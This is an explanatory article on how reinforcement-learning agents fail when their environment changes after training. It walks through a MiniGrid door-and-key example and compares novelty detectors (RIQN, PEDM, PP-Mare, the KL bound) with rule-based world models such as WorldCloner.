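# Novelty detection and neuro-symbolic world models as defences for reinforcement-learning agents in new environments

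## Why trained agents fail when their environment changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers have used it to play board games and video games, run industrial heating and cooling, and control plasma in fusion experiments. The standard methods assume that the environment works the same way after training as it did during training. If the environment changes, an agent that performed very well can fail abruptly.

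Researchers have worked on two defences for agents whose environment changes after training. A novelty detector compares what happens around the agent with what one would expect from training, and raises an alarm when they differ. A neuro-symbolic system pairs a neural network, which usually picks the actions, with a model of the world written as explicit rules. People can read the rules, and a program can correct them and use them to retrain the network.

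### An agent, a door and two keys

The example comes from MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds for testing learning algorithms. In Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the official description of one of them, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green goal square. Add a second key, so that a yellow one fits the lock and a blue one doesn't, and the basic terms of reinforcement learning all have something to attach to:

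- The *state* is everything about the world that bears on what happens next: where the agent stands and which way it faces, what it carries, where the keys lie, whether the door is open, closed or locked.
- An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent. Here it is the agent's direction plus a patch of 7 by 7 tiles, each coded by object, colour and door state.
- The *actions* that do anything are turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle, which works the door.
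- The *transition function*, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. With the yellow key in hand, toggling the locked door unlocks it with probability 1.
- An *episode* is one attempt. It ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps.
- The *reward* is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) on success and 0 on failure. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that gets there in 20 earns 0.82.
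- The *policy* is the learned rule that picks the next action.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1.

In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) follows convention in defining a Markov decision process (MDP) as M = ⟨S, A, R, P⟩, where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, R the reward function and P the transition function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The standard formulation also assumes that the process is *stationary*, meaning that P and R stay fixed over time, and this assumption fails when the environment changes.

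Early in training the agent moves more or less at random (*exploration*), and eventually it carries the yellow key to the door and reaches the goal by chance. As it receives rewards, it shifts towards repeating the actions that led to them (*exploitation*). After enough episodes the policy stops improving (it has *converged*), and developers usually switch learning off before they deploy the agent.

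Now someone re-keys the door so that only the blue key opens it. Balloch defines a novelty as a "sudden, unanticipatable, previously unseen change" that turns one environment into another. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a move from M to a new process M′, at a time the agent cannot know in advance. For the door, S, A and R are the same in M and M′. Only the part of P that covers toggling a locked door with a key in hand differs: the yellow key no longer opens the door, and the blue key now does.

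### Why the old policy fails

That small change to P is enough to reduce the return to zero. Let s be the state where the agent stands at the locked door holding the yellow key. Under M, toggling unlocked the door and the agent reached a reward after a short walk, so training gave s a high value and made toggling the preferred action there. Under M′, toggling leaves the agent in s. If the policy always toggles in s, the state's value satisfies V(s) = 0 + γV(s), and with γ below 1 the only solution is V(s) = 0. The agent toggles until it reaches the step limit, and its stored estimate of V(s) stays high because nothing updates it.

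An agent that still explored would eventually drop this routine and try the blue key, but a converged agent rarely does because training has pushed the probability of other actions close to zero. The agent also has no component that checks whether P has changed since training. Its policy maps states to actions, so when a state looks like one from training, the agent responds as it learned to in training.

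*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes an extension of MiniGrid that changes the rules of a grid world at a chosen moment. In one experiment, an agent learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. It trained for 500,000 steps, just under 2,000 episodes, on a 6-by-6 grid with two keys and one door. The lock then changed so that the other key opened it. Without further learning, the trained agent scored only 0.0531, compared with zero for an agent acting at random. One episode of further learning raised the score to 0.22, but the policy took about 300,000 more steps to converge again, at a reward of about 0.8. The experiment tested one algorithm on one change, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. The rough scale is still informative, because relearning took more than half as many steps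 as the original training, for a change that a person would sort out by trying the other key.

Much larger systems have shown the same brittleness. Balloch points to AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft, and to KataGo, an open-source Go program. After a handful of games a human player found a strategy that AlphaStar had no answer to, and researchers found one that beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15. Neither system could learn from its defeats, because learning was off. (From the agent's side an opponent is part of the environment, so a new way of playing is a change in what follows from its moves.)

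The most systematic evidence comes from Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They altered Atari games by overwriting the game's memory, mostly to make them easier. In one variant of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the cars stand still. About 130 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both it and its variant. The human players did better on the variant in 13 of the 15 games, while the trained agents mostly did worse. Even IMPALA, the best of the standard deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

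The agents seem to have failed partly because of what they had learned. In Pong the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height from the paddle without tracking the ball. This works well until the paddle stops moving. The comparison with people is uneven, though, because people bring a lifetime of experience with roads and balls to a ten-minute practice session, while the agents had only the game. IMPALA's average across a wider set of variants was also still above the human reference score, so an agent can lose half its score and still play well.

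Training on more variety can prepare an agent for changes that somebody thought of in advance. If the locks on the training doors had changed at random, the policy could have learned to try one key and then the other, and Balloch acknowledges that this kind of robustness is often simple to add. But the method needs a list of possible changes, and a novelty is by definition a change that is not on the list. In complex environments, trying to cover everything soon takes an impractical amount of data and computing.

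### The changes a defence has to face

Protecting an agent requires knowing what kinds of change to look for, and these kinds differ in ways that affect detection.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensory anomalies, which alter the agent's observations but not how the environment works, from semantic anomalies, which alter the transition function. In plainer terms, these are *sensory changes* and *dynamics changes*. A smudge on a robot's camera is a sensory change, while different gravity is a dynamics change. In the grid world, a fault that makes both keys look grey would be a sensory change. The lock still takes the yellow key, but the agent can no longer tell which key that is. Its observation no longer identifies the state, so the MDP has become partially observable.

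The re-keyed door changes only the environment's dynamics, so every image the agent receives looks normal. A detector that only checks whether the current image is *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, will miss the change when the agent first reaches the door. The evidence is in the combination of a state, an action and the state that follows, so it doesn't exist until the agent toggles the lock. Better perception solves only part of the problem. When Blüml and colleagues tested agents that receive a list of objects and positions instead of raw pixels, colour changes barely affected them, but most gameplay changes still cut their scores heavily.

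Changes also differ in how long they last. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses the word novelty only for permanent shifts, not for one-off errors of sensing or transition. An agent at a locked door may struggle to tell the two apart. If the old lock failed one time in ten, a single failed toggle is weak evidence that the lock has been re-keyed. Three failures in a row would happen by chance only once in a thousand tries (0.1³, if the failures are independent), so re-keying becomes the better explanation. Waiting for more failures reduces false alarms but delays detection, and every detector has to make some version of this trade-off.

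Changes also differ in how they affect the best solution, and the NovGrid paper by Balloch and colleagues sorts novelties into three classes on this basis. A *barrier* novelty makes the best solution longer, a *shortcut* novelty makes it shorter, and a *delta* novelty requires a different solution of the same length. The table applies these classes to the door, using invented step counts and a limit of 100 steps. Before the change, the trained policy needed 20 steps and earned a reward of 0.82.

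| Novelty | Change to the door | Best route now | Best reward now | Reward of the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Needs both keys at once | 30 steps | 0.73 | 0 |
| Delta | Needs the blue key instead of the yellow | 20 steps | 0.82 | 0 |
| Shortcut | No longer locked | 12 steps | 0.89 | 0.82 |

In the last row, unlike the others, the old policy earns the same reward as before while still fetching a key that it no longer needs. A drop in reward therefore can't reveal the change, and a converged agent never reaches the door without the key, so it never observes that the key is unnecessary. More generally, Balloch and colleagues (2023) point out that an agent may never notice a novelty that lies off its usual path.

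Some changes don't affect the best solution. If the walls turn from grey to green, for example, the agent should still behave the same way. Balloch calls these changes nuisance novelties and notes that they can disrupt methods that react to any change, whatever its effect. An alarm can therefore be accurate but useless to the operator. A change that does matter can also go undetected, and the most troubling case is an agent that stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal, which a later section covers.

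### World models, neural and symbolic

To detect that a lock has been re-keyed, an agent must compare the result of an action with the result it expected. A *world model* provides this expectation by learning to predict the next state or observation from the current one and the action. PPO has no world model and learns the policy directly from experience. Other methods also learn a world model and use it to plan or to generate practice runs for the policy.

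Dreamer, the neural world model that Balloch's dissertation uses throughout, compresses each image into a short code and keeps a running numerical summary of the episode so far. One network computes the new summary from the previous summary, the previous code and the last action. Another uses the new summary to predict the code for the next image before that image arrives. Further networks turn the result into a predicted image and a predicted reward. When the agent is at the locked door with the yellow key and its action is toggle, a well-trained model of this type predicts an image in which the door is no longer locked. After the door is re-keyed, the camera image shows a locked door, and a program can measure the difference between the two images.

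Dreamer's knowledge of the lock is spread across network weights that also encode walls, floors and everything else, so no one can identify the weight that stands for "yellow opens the door". Correcting the prediction may take many examples, and training on the new data alone can erase older knowledge, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

A *symbolic world model* holds the same knowledge as a rule over named features. WorldCloner, the system that Balloch and colleagues built in 2023, stores rules with a condition on the state, a condition on the action, and an effect, which is the difference between the state after and the state before. Written out in words, the door rule is roughly:

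If the agent is in front of the locked door, carries the yellow key, and takes the toggle action, the door unlocks.

After the re-keying, the first toggle meets both of the rule's conditions but has no effect, which shows which rule is wrong and how. From that single observation, the program can replace the rule with one whose effect is "no change", without altering the rules about walls and movement. However, the correction covers only what the agent has experienced. After the yellow key fails, the model still has no information that the blue key works until the agent has tried it.

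WorldCloner's rules are clear, but they depend on a list of named features. MiniGrid supplies these ready-made, including object types, colours, positions and lock states. A robot with a camera would first need another system to extract such features from images, and that system would make its own errors. If the feature that matters isn't on the list, no rule built from the listed features can describe the change properly. This would happen, for example, if a lock began to depend on the time of day and the list had no clock.

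### Detecting, characterising, adapting

Responding to a novelty involves three tasks. *Detection* is noticing that something has changed. *Characterisation* is working out what has changed, in this case that the yellow key no longer fits the lock. *Adaptation* is changing the agent so that it performs well again, here by fetching the blue key. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019), which draws on plans for the US defence research programme SAIL-ON, lists similar abilities as monitoring, diagnosis and repair. In its example, an underwater vehicle starts veering to the right. Monitoring detects the deviation, diagnosis has to determine whether the cause is a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and the repair depends on that diagnosis.

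The sources disagree on whether detection is needed. Zollicoffer and colleagues hold that a novelty must be detected before anyone can respond to it, either by halting the agent and calling an operator or by letting the agent adapt. Balloch writes that adaptation requires neither explicit detection nor characterisation, and the PPO agent at the re-keyed door supports him, since it recovered simply because learning was still on. The two views are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether the agent is still learning. An agent that never stops learning can adapt without an alarm, although it needs a great many steps and there is little guarantee that its policy will settle. Deployed agents normally have learning switched off, so they need something to switch it back on. Halting an agent requires a trigger whether or not it is still learning.

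The simplest way to detect a change would be to raise an alarm when the reward falls. Zollicoffer and colleagues reject this because in a high-stakes setting the fall may come too late for the agent to recover. The door example shows a milder version of this problem. The environment gives a reward only at the goal, so the first sign of failure is a reward of zero when the step limit runs out, long after the agent's first failed attempt to toggle the door. Shortcut novelties, as the table showed, don't reduce the reward at all.

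Langley also recommends measuring how quickly an agent detects a change separately from how quickly it recovers afterwards. Otherwise, a fast detector paired with a slow learner can get the same score as a slow detector paired with a fast learner, and researchers cannot tell which part to improve.

### How to score a detector

Most detectors compute an *anomaly score* at each step, a number that should rise when the environment departs from training. Suppose someone runs a detector on nine episodes at the door and notes the highest score in each (all the numbers are invented):

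| | Highest anomaly score in each episode |
|---|---|
| Five normal episodes, old lock | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 |
| Four episodes after the re-keying | 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of normal cases that the detector flags. With the alarm threshold at 0.5, the detector flags one of the five normal episodes, a false positive rate of 20%, and catches three of the four re-keyed episodes. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces the false positive rate to zero, but the detector then catches only two of the four re-keyed episodes.

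*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the scores without using a threshold. It equals the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. Five normal and four re-keyed episodes give 20 pairs to compare. The re-keyed episode at 0.35 scores higher than three of the normal ones, the one at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the other two score higher than all five. The re-keyed episode therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. A good AUROC means that a useful threshold may exist, but somebody still has to find it without having seen the novelty.

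*Detection delay* is the number of steps from the moment the change can first be observed to the alarm. In the episode that peaked at 0.80, suppose the re-keying happened before the start and the agent spent 30 steps collecting the yellow key and walking to the door. It first toggles the lock at step 31, and from that step the scores are 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. An alarm set at 0.5 goes off at step 34, a delay of 3 steps. Counting from the start of the episode would add 30 steps in which there was nothing to detect. Setting the alarm at 0.75 lowers the false positive rate but increases the delay in this episode to 5 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues report both AUROC and the number of steps to detection, which makes sense because a detector can separate the two kinds of episode very well but too late to help.

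A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per step or per episode. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of normal steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a normal 100-step episode is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An operator who had to halt the agent at each alarm would stop most normal episodes.

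## Detecting change from the prediction errors of a neural world model

A program can detect changes in an environment by comparing what the agent observes with the predictions of a world model that learned the original environment. Some error is normal, because no model is perfect and many environments are partly random. If the errors grow and stay large, the environment has probably changed.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that a single large prediction error may come from a changed environment or from a step that was always hard to predict. For example, a walking robot's next position is harder to predict when a foot hits the ground than when the foot swings through the air. A detector therefore needs an estimate of how much error is normal, and detectors differ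 mainly in how they make this estimate.

### Two early detectors, RIQN and PEDM

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built a detector around a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN). An ordinary network predicts a single value for, say, the angle of a pole at the next step. A quantile network takes a fraction such as 0.9 as an extra input and returns the value that the angle should fall below 90% of the time. Feeding it random fractions produces random samples of the angle, which show the range of plausible outcomes. "Recurrent" means the network keeps a memory of earlier steps.

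RIQN uses one such network for each feature of the observation. Danesh and Fern trained five versions of the whole model (an *ensemble*) from different starting points and drew eight samples from each. The anomaly score at a step is the average absolute distance between these 40 samples and the observed values. A procedure called CUSUM adds up the scores over time and triggers the alarm when the total passes a limit.

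They tested RIQN on seven simulated control tasks, with observations of 4 to 28 numbers. At a random moment in each test run, they corrupted some of the sensors or changed the dynamics, for instance by adding wind or altering gravity. They kept the changes mild enough that the agent didn't crash straight away, because a crash is easy to detect and an alarm should come before it. RIQN's AUROC for sensor faults was above 0.97 in six of the seven tasks. Its AUROC for dynamics changes was between 0.78 and 0.87.

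The alarms themselves were less useful. Danesh and Fern found that the detector raised false alarms at roughly 10% of normal time points, or about one every ten steps. They wrote that this rate needs to fall by orders of magnitude.

In their tests, detection also depended on how far ahead the model predicted. One-step predictions often missed slow sensor drift because the sensor hardly drifts in one step, and predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead worked much better. But predicting 20 steps ahead delays the alarm by at least 20 steps, and the one-step version was usually better for sudden faults.

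RIQN predicts from past observations and never receives the agent's action. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, added the action as an input. Their probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) works in four steps:

1. Five networks each take the current state and action, and each outputs a mean and a variance for every feature of the next state.
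2. A program draws 200 samples from each network's distribution, which gives 1,000 possible next states.
3. After the action, it computes the squared error of each sample against the real next state, averaged over the features.
4. The anomaly score is the smallest of the 1,000 errors.

PEDM takes the smallest error to allow for normal randomness. Suppose, for illustration, that the samples for a robot's joint angle are spread between 10 and 14 degrees. If the joint ends up at 13.2 degrees, some sample will be very close and the score will be near zero. An average over all the samples would penalise this normal outcome because the samples are spread out. If the joint ends up at 20 degrees, the nearest sample is at 14 and the score is 6², or 36. Haider and colleagues compared the minimum with the mean, median and maximum, and the minimum worked best in all their tests. With enough samples,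 one would in principle land near any outcome, including an abnormal one, but they didn't see this happen with 200 samples per network.

The researchers also tried ignoring the real outcome and using the spread of the networks' predictions as the score, expecting the networks to disagree in unfamiliar situations. This did worse. They suspect that the networks often make the same mistake with the same confidence, so agreement between them would not show that a situation is familiar.

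Adding the action as an input improved detection only slightly in tests, even though the action affects what happens next. When Mittag and colleagues ran their own transition-based detector with and without actions in six environments, actions raised the AUROC by 0.010 and shortened the detection delay by 6 steps. The gain is probably small because a converged policy nearly always takes the same action in the same state, so a model without actions can still learn what usually follows.

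There are two reasons to be careful with the published scores. First, Haider and colleagues could not reproduce RIQN's original results. In their tests with strong dynamics changes, RIQN's AUROC was 0.42 to 0.67, while PEDM's was 0.85 to 0.96. Second, both teams compared steps before a change with steps after it in the same episode, and a model's errors can drift upwards during an episode even when nothing changes. A detector then gets a good AUROC just because the anomalous steps come later. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, avoided this by comparing each score with the one at the same step of a matching normal episode. With this comparison, the AUROC of one of their detectors, which used neither RIQN's method nor PEDM's, fell from 0.90 to 0.54.

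### Comparing images

RIQN and PEDM were designed for short lists of numbers such as joint angles. For agents that take images as input, an older technique uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder trained only on normal images should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image serves as the anomaly score.

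In *A Simple Way to Incorporate Novelty Detection in World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) tried this with DreamerV2, a version of the Dreamer world model described earlier. One test added lava near the goal of a MiniGrid level. The errors on normal and changed images overlapped so much that no threshold would have separated them. The technique also can't detect a change like the re-keyed door, because each image looks normal by itself and the network can rebuild it well.

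The same authors' alternative, PP-Mare, compares two images that Dreamer generates for the same step. Dreamer generates the *prior* image from what it predicted before the camera image arrived, and the *posterior* image from its code after the camera image arrived. The score is the average absolute difference between them over all N pixels:

score = (1/N) × Σ |prior pixel − posterior pixel|

In a familiar environment, the image the model predicts should be nearly the same as the one the agent observes. When the agent uses the right key on a door that no longer opens, the two images differ visibly. An operator can compare them to see what the model predicted and what actually happened, which a number alone would not show.

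PP-Mare has two weaknesses. The number of changed pixels is a poor measure of how much a change matters, since a door may fill one tile while a harmless background change fills the screen. PP-Mare also needs a threshold, and the best values ranged from 0.5 for two Atari games to 7 for a simulated walking body. Someone has to choose the threshold before deployment, without knowing how large the novelty will be.

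### The KL bound

In their 2025 paper, Zollicoffer and colleagues keep PP-Mare for comparison and propose a detector with no threshold to tune, the *KL bound*. It works inside DreamerV2, on three quantities at each step t:

- The *image* xₜ is what the camera shows.
- The *history* hₜ is Dreamer's running summary of the episode, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where a is the action. It therefore includes the action just taken, but not the new image.
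- The *latent code* zₜ is the model's compressed description of the current situation. In DreamerV2 it consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each.

Dreamer's networks output probabilities for the values of z. The detector computes these probabilities four times, with different information each time. To remove the history, it replaces h with a vector of zeros, written h₀.

| Prediction of the code | Information used | Notation |
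|---|---|---|
| Full | History and image | p(z \| h, x) |
| History-only | History | p(z \| h) |
| Image-only | Image | p(z \| h₀, x) |
| Blank | Neither | p(z \| h₀) |

The full prediction is the best informed, so it serves as the reference. To measure how far each of the others is from it, the detector uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(z) × log(P(z) ÷ Q(z)), summed over all values of z

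The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes large when Q gives a low probability to something that P considers likely. This produces three numbers:

- D_history = KL[full ‖ history-only]
- D_image = KL[full ‖ image-only]
- D_blank = KL[full ‖ blank]

D_history is the model's surprise, because it measures how much the new image changed the prediction. The environment counts as normal as long as

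D_history ≤ D_blank − D_image

and the detector raises an alarm at any step where this fails.

After some algebra, the left side is the average of log(p(z | h, x) ÷ p(z | h)), and the right side is the average of log(p(z | h₀, x) ÷ p(z | h₀)), with both averages weighted by the full prediction. Each side therefore measures how much the image improves the prediction of the code, when the model already has the history (left) or has none (right). In a familiar environment, the history predicts most of what the image will show, so the image improves that prediction only a little, but it would improve a prediction made without history a lot. An alarm means that the image improved the prediction made from the history more than it would have improved the one made without it.

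The inequality can fail in two ways. If D_image is larger than D_blank, meaning that the image alone leads to a worse prediction than no information at all, the right side is negative. A KL divergence is never negative, so the alarm goes off whatever the value of D_history. Otherwise the right side is zero or positive, and the alarm goes off when D_history exceeds it, usually because the history led the model to predict the wrong thing.

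Nobody has to choose a threshold, because the same network computes both sides from the same image and the limit changes from step to step. The drawback is that operators can't adjust the limit. An operator who finds the alarm too sensitive could add a safety margin to the right side, but that margin would need tuning like any other threshold.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the latent code has one variable with three values, "unlocked", "locked" and "something else". The agent has just toggled the door with the yellow key. Each cell in the upper half of the table gives the probabilities of the three values in that order. The divergences use natural logarithms.

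| | Old lock, door unlocks | Re-keyed lock, door stays locked | Old lock, door unlocks but looks unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-only | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Image-only | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.95 |
| Blank | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 |
| Full | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
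| D_history | 0.01 | 3.76 | 0.03 |
| D_blank | 2.17 | 2.17 | 1.80 |
| D_image | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.91 |
| D_blank − D_image | 2.12 | 2.12 | −2.11 |
| Alarm? | No | Yes | Yes |

With the old lock, the history-only prediction is already almost right. D_history is far below the limit of 2.12 and there is no alarm.

After the re-keying, the model still predicts an unlocked door from the history, but the image shows a locked one. Most of D_history comes from the value "locked", which contributes 0.98 × log(0.98 ÷ 0.02), or about 3.81. The limit is unchanged, because a locked door is as easy to recognise as an unlocked one. D_history now exceeds the limit, so the alarm goes off on the first failed toggle.

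In the last column, the lock works as before, but the door is painted in a pattern that never appeared in training. The history keeps the full prediction close to "unlocked", so D_history is tiny and a detector based only on surprise would miss the change. From the image alone, however, the model predicts "something else" with 95% probability. This is worse than the blank prediction, so the right side becomes negative and the alarm goes off.

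When the full prediction is nearly certain of one value, the whole rule reduces to a product. The alarm goes off if

(history-only probability of that value) × (image-only probability) < (blank probability)

For the re-keyed lock this is 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018, well below 0.10. The unreliable lock from the previous section fails one time in ten in normal operation, and a model that had learned this would give "locked" a history-only probability of 0.10. The product would be 0.09, just below 0.10, so a normal failure would set off the alarm. If the lock failed three times in ten, the product would be 0.27 and there would be no alarm. The KL bound tests each step separately, whereas CUSUM accumulates evidence over time. This makes the KL bound fast but leaves it prone to false alarms on rare, normal events.

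### Why the inequality should hold in a familiar environment

Dreamer is trained to minimise a loss with three parts: the error of the reconstructed image, the error of the predicted reward, and D_history itself. A well-trained model should therefore have a D_history near zero wherever the environment behaves as it did in training.

Zollicoffer and colleagues derive the right side from cross-entropy, H(P, Q) = −Σ P(z) × log Q(z), which measures how badly Q predicts outcomes that follow P. They start with the difference H(full, blank) − H(full, image-only). Each cross-entropy equals the entropy of P plus KL[P ‖ Q]. P is the full prediction in both terms, so its entropy cancels, leaving D_blank − D_image. If the image is informative, this difference should be clearly above zero while D_history stays close to zero, and the inequality holds.

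The argument has gaps, so the case for the bound rests on experiments. Training keeps D_history below some small number ε, so the inequality is guaranteed to hold only if the right side is at least ε. The derivation infers this from the right side being at least zero, which doesn't follow. Even for an ideal model with a D_history of exactly zero, the right side can be negative unless the image is informative on average. The paper acknowledges that KL divergence isn't a true distance, that the inequality can fail without any novelty, and that the bound is an approximation for detection, not a strict guarantee.

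Their training curves are encouraging. In unchanged Atari games, the right side stayed above the left. In MiniGrid, an early version of the detector flagged every new stimulus at the start of training and stopped as Dreamer learned the environment. Scores also tend to be higher in the first few steps of an episode, when there is almost no history. Because the model learns only from places the policy visits, it can treat an ordinary but rarely seen view as novel, a problem covered in a later section.

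### How well it works

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained DreamerV2 agents in unchanged environments, switched learning off, and ran each agent for 300 episodes per novelty. They tested five novelties in MiniGrid, twelve in four Atari games, and 24 in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that an agent controls by moving their joints. The novelties included a door that no longer opens, invisible cars, longer limbs and noisy images. They timed detection from the moment a novelty could first be observed, for example when the agent first tried the broken door.

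The clearest result is the KL bound's low false positive rate, which was at most 0.01 in every unchanged environment. RIQN's rate averaged 0.31 on the Atari games and 0.28 on the control tasks, and reached 0.52 in MiniGrid. PP-Mare's rate was also low, at 0.04 in the game Boxing and 0.03 in MiniGrid, but only with a threshold tuned to each environment.

The KL bound detected changes well in Atari, where its AUROC was about 0.95 or higher for 10 of the 12 changes. In the control suite, its AUROC passed 0.9 for only 12 of the 24 changes. The selected results below include several of its weakest. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the average delay in steps.

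| Change | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: movement actions reversed | 0.99, under 0.1 | 0.96, 0.1 | 0.89, 2.3 |
| Freeway: cars freeze | 0.99, under 0.1 | 0.93, 2.6 | 0.98, 0.5 |
| Boxing: one of the agent's arms disabled | 0.71, 52.6 | 0.61, 22.5 | 0.51, 347.5 |
| Seaquest: gravity gradually increases | 0.95, 45.8 | 0.88, 24.1 | 0.39, 157.3 |
| Cartpole: joints strongly damped | 0.77, 25.0 | 0.45, 94.5 | 0.52, 1.7 |
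| Quadruped: joints strongly damped | 0.51, 112.9 | 0.42, 52.9 | 0.49, 103.0 |
| Walker: weak noise in the observations | 0.57, 17.6 | 0.41, 50.9 | 0.88, 2.7 |

Damping makes a joint resist movement. Neither weak nor strong damping was usefully detectable on the four-legged body, where the KL bound's AUROCs were 0.512 and 0.507, about chance. This is plausibly because damping changes each movement only slightly, so every one-step prediction stays nearly right and the bound never adds up the small errors. Danesh and Fern had trouble detecting sensor drift from one-step predictions, which fits this explanation. How much a missed change matters depends on its effect on the agent, and Haider and colleagues consider a miss tolerable as long as the policy performs as well as before.

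The delay of 52.6 steps in Boxing is harder to excuse. Counting began when the agent first tried to use the disabled arm, so the evidence was available from the beginning. PP-Mare detected the change faster in Boxing and Seaquest, although its AUROC was lower in both. RIQN did better than the KL bound on weak noise in all four control tasks.

Beating RIQN by a wide margin is less impressive than it looks, because Haider and colleagues had already failed to reproduce its published results, and Danesh and Fern had not tried it on video games. PP-Mare is probably the more informative comparison because it uses the same Dreamer model as the KL bound. Compared with PP-Mare, the KL bound has a better AUROC in most tests and no threshold to tune. Both methods were also developed before Atari and the control suite were chosen as test environments, which makes it less likely that they were fitted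 to those tests.

The KL bound needed about 1/500 of RIQN's computing time on Atari and 1/1,300 on the control tasks, because RIQN scores every feature of the observation separately. This advantage assumes that the agent already has a suitable world model. The developers of a PPO agent would have to train one just for the detector. PEDM is easier to add to an existing agent, since it can learn from the recorded steps of any policy.

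Zollicoffer and colleagues checked whether the agent's choice of action became less certain when the world model's surprise was high, and found only a weak relationship. The policy's uncertainty therefore doesn't seem to be a simpler way to detect change, because an agent can be fully confident in its action even when the world model's prediction has just failed.

Results also depend on the kind of world model. The bound was adapted to IRIS, a world model built on a transformer (the network design behind most language models), and tested on three changes to Freeway. False positives stayed at or below 0.01, but the AUROC fell to between 0.68 and 0.88, compared with about 0.99 for DreamerV2, and delays rose to between 3 and 13 steps. IRIS has no exact equivalent of Dreamer's history, so the four predictions had to be improvised, and a better version was left to future work. The bound can't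 be applied directly to *diffusion* world models, which generate the next image directly by removing noise step by step and have no latent code whose probabilities it could compare. PP-Mare works with diffusion models and reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on the same three changes.

### What the false positive rates and delays count

The paper reports false positive rates without stating whether they are per step or per episode. If they are per step, it matters a lot how far below 0.01 the true rate is, because several of the Atari changes began at step 300. Only 5% of episodes would reach that step without a false alarm if the rate were exactly 1% per step, compared with 97% if it were one in 10,000 steps.

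The rate may be per step, since Danesh and Fern counted RIQN's false alarms per time point, and Zollicoffer and colleagues cite that result as agreeing with their own. If so, RIQN's short delays lose most of their value. Its false positive rate in Cartpole was 68%, and a detector that fired at random on 68% of steps would raise an alarm after about half a step on average, whether or not anything had changed. RIQN's delay of 1.7 steps for the damped Cartpole, where its AUROC was 0.52, looks like the result of such false alarms.

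The average delays have a similar problem. They cover all episodes with a novelty, but the paper doesn't explain how it counts an episode in which the alarm never goes off. If a detector reacts instantly in nine episodes and misses the change in a tenth, which runs for another 500 steps, the average delay is 0 when the missed episode is left out and 50 when it is counted as 500 steps. The 52.6 steps in Boxing could therefore describe a detector that is always slow, or one that is usually quick and sometimes fails completely, and the difference would matter to an operator. The paper also doesn't explain how an alarm before the change affects the average.

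The amount of testing is uncertain too. The main text gives 300 episodes per novelty, while an appendix gives 50,000 steps. One change in Seaquest began at step 500, so 300 episodes that reached it would need at least 150,000 steps.

Finally, the AUROC describes only part of the detector, because it was computed from D_history alone, while the alarm depends on both sides of the inequality. The painted door in the worked example sets off the alarm with a D_history of only 0.03, so a ranking by D_history would place it among the normal steps. The reported AUROC can therefore be too low as a measure of the alarm's performance. It can also be too high, because a good ranking by D_history doesn't guarantee that the moving limit falls in the right place.

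## Learning a world model made of rules and detecting when a rule breaks

A detector built on a neural world model has to determine whether an error is larger than usual. This is easier with rules, because in an environment without randomness a correct rule always predicts the right result, so one wrong prediction shows that the rule no longer fits. A rule-based detector can also report which rule failed, so an operator immediately learns something about the change.

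### How WorldCloner learns its rules

Each WorldCloner rule links a state condition and an action to an effect. Balloch and colleagues write the condition as a range for each named feature. The range is an interval for a numerical feature, such as the agent's column, and a set of allowed values for a categorical feature, such as the colour of a key. A state meets the condition only if every feature lies within its range. A condition on two numerical features is therefore a rectangle on the grid, and a condition on more features is a box in more dimensions. One rule can have several separate boxes.

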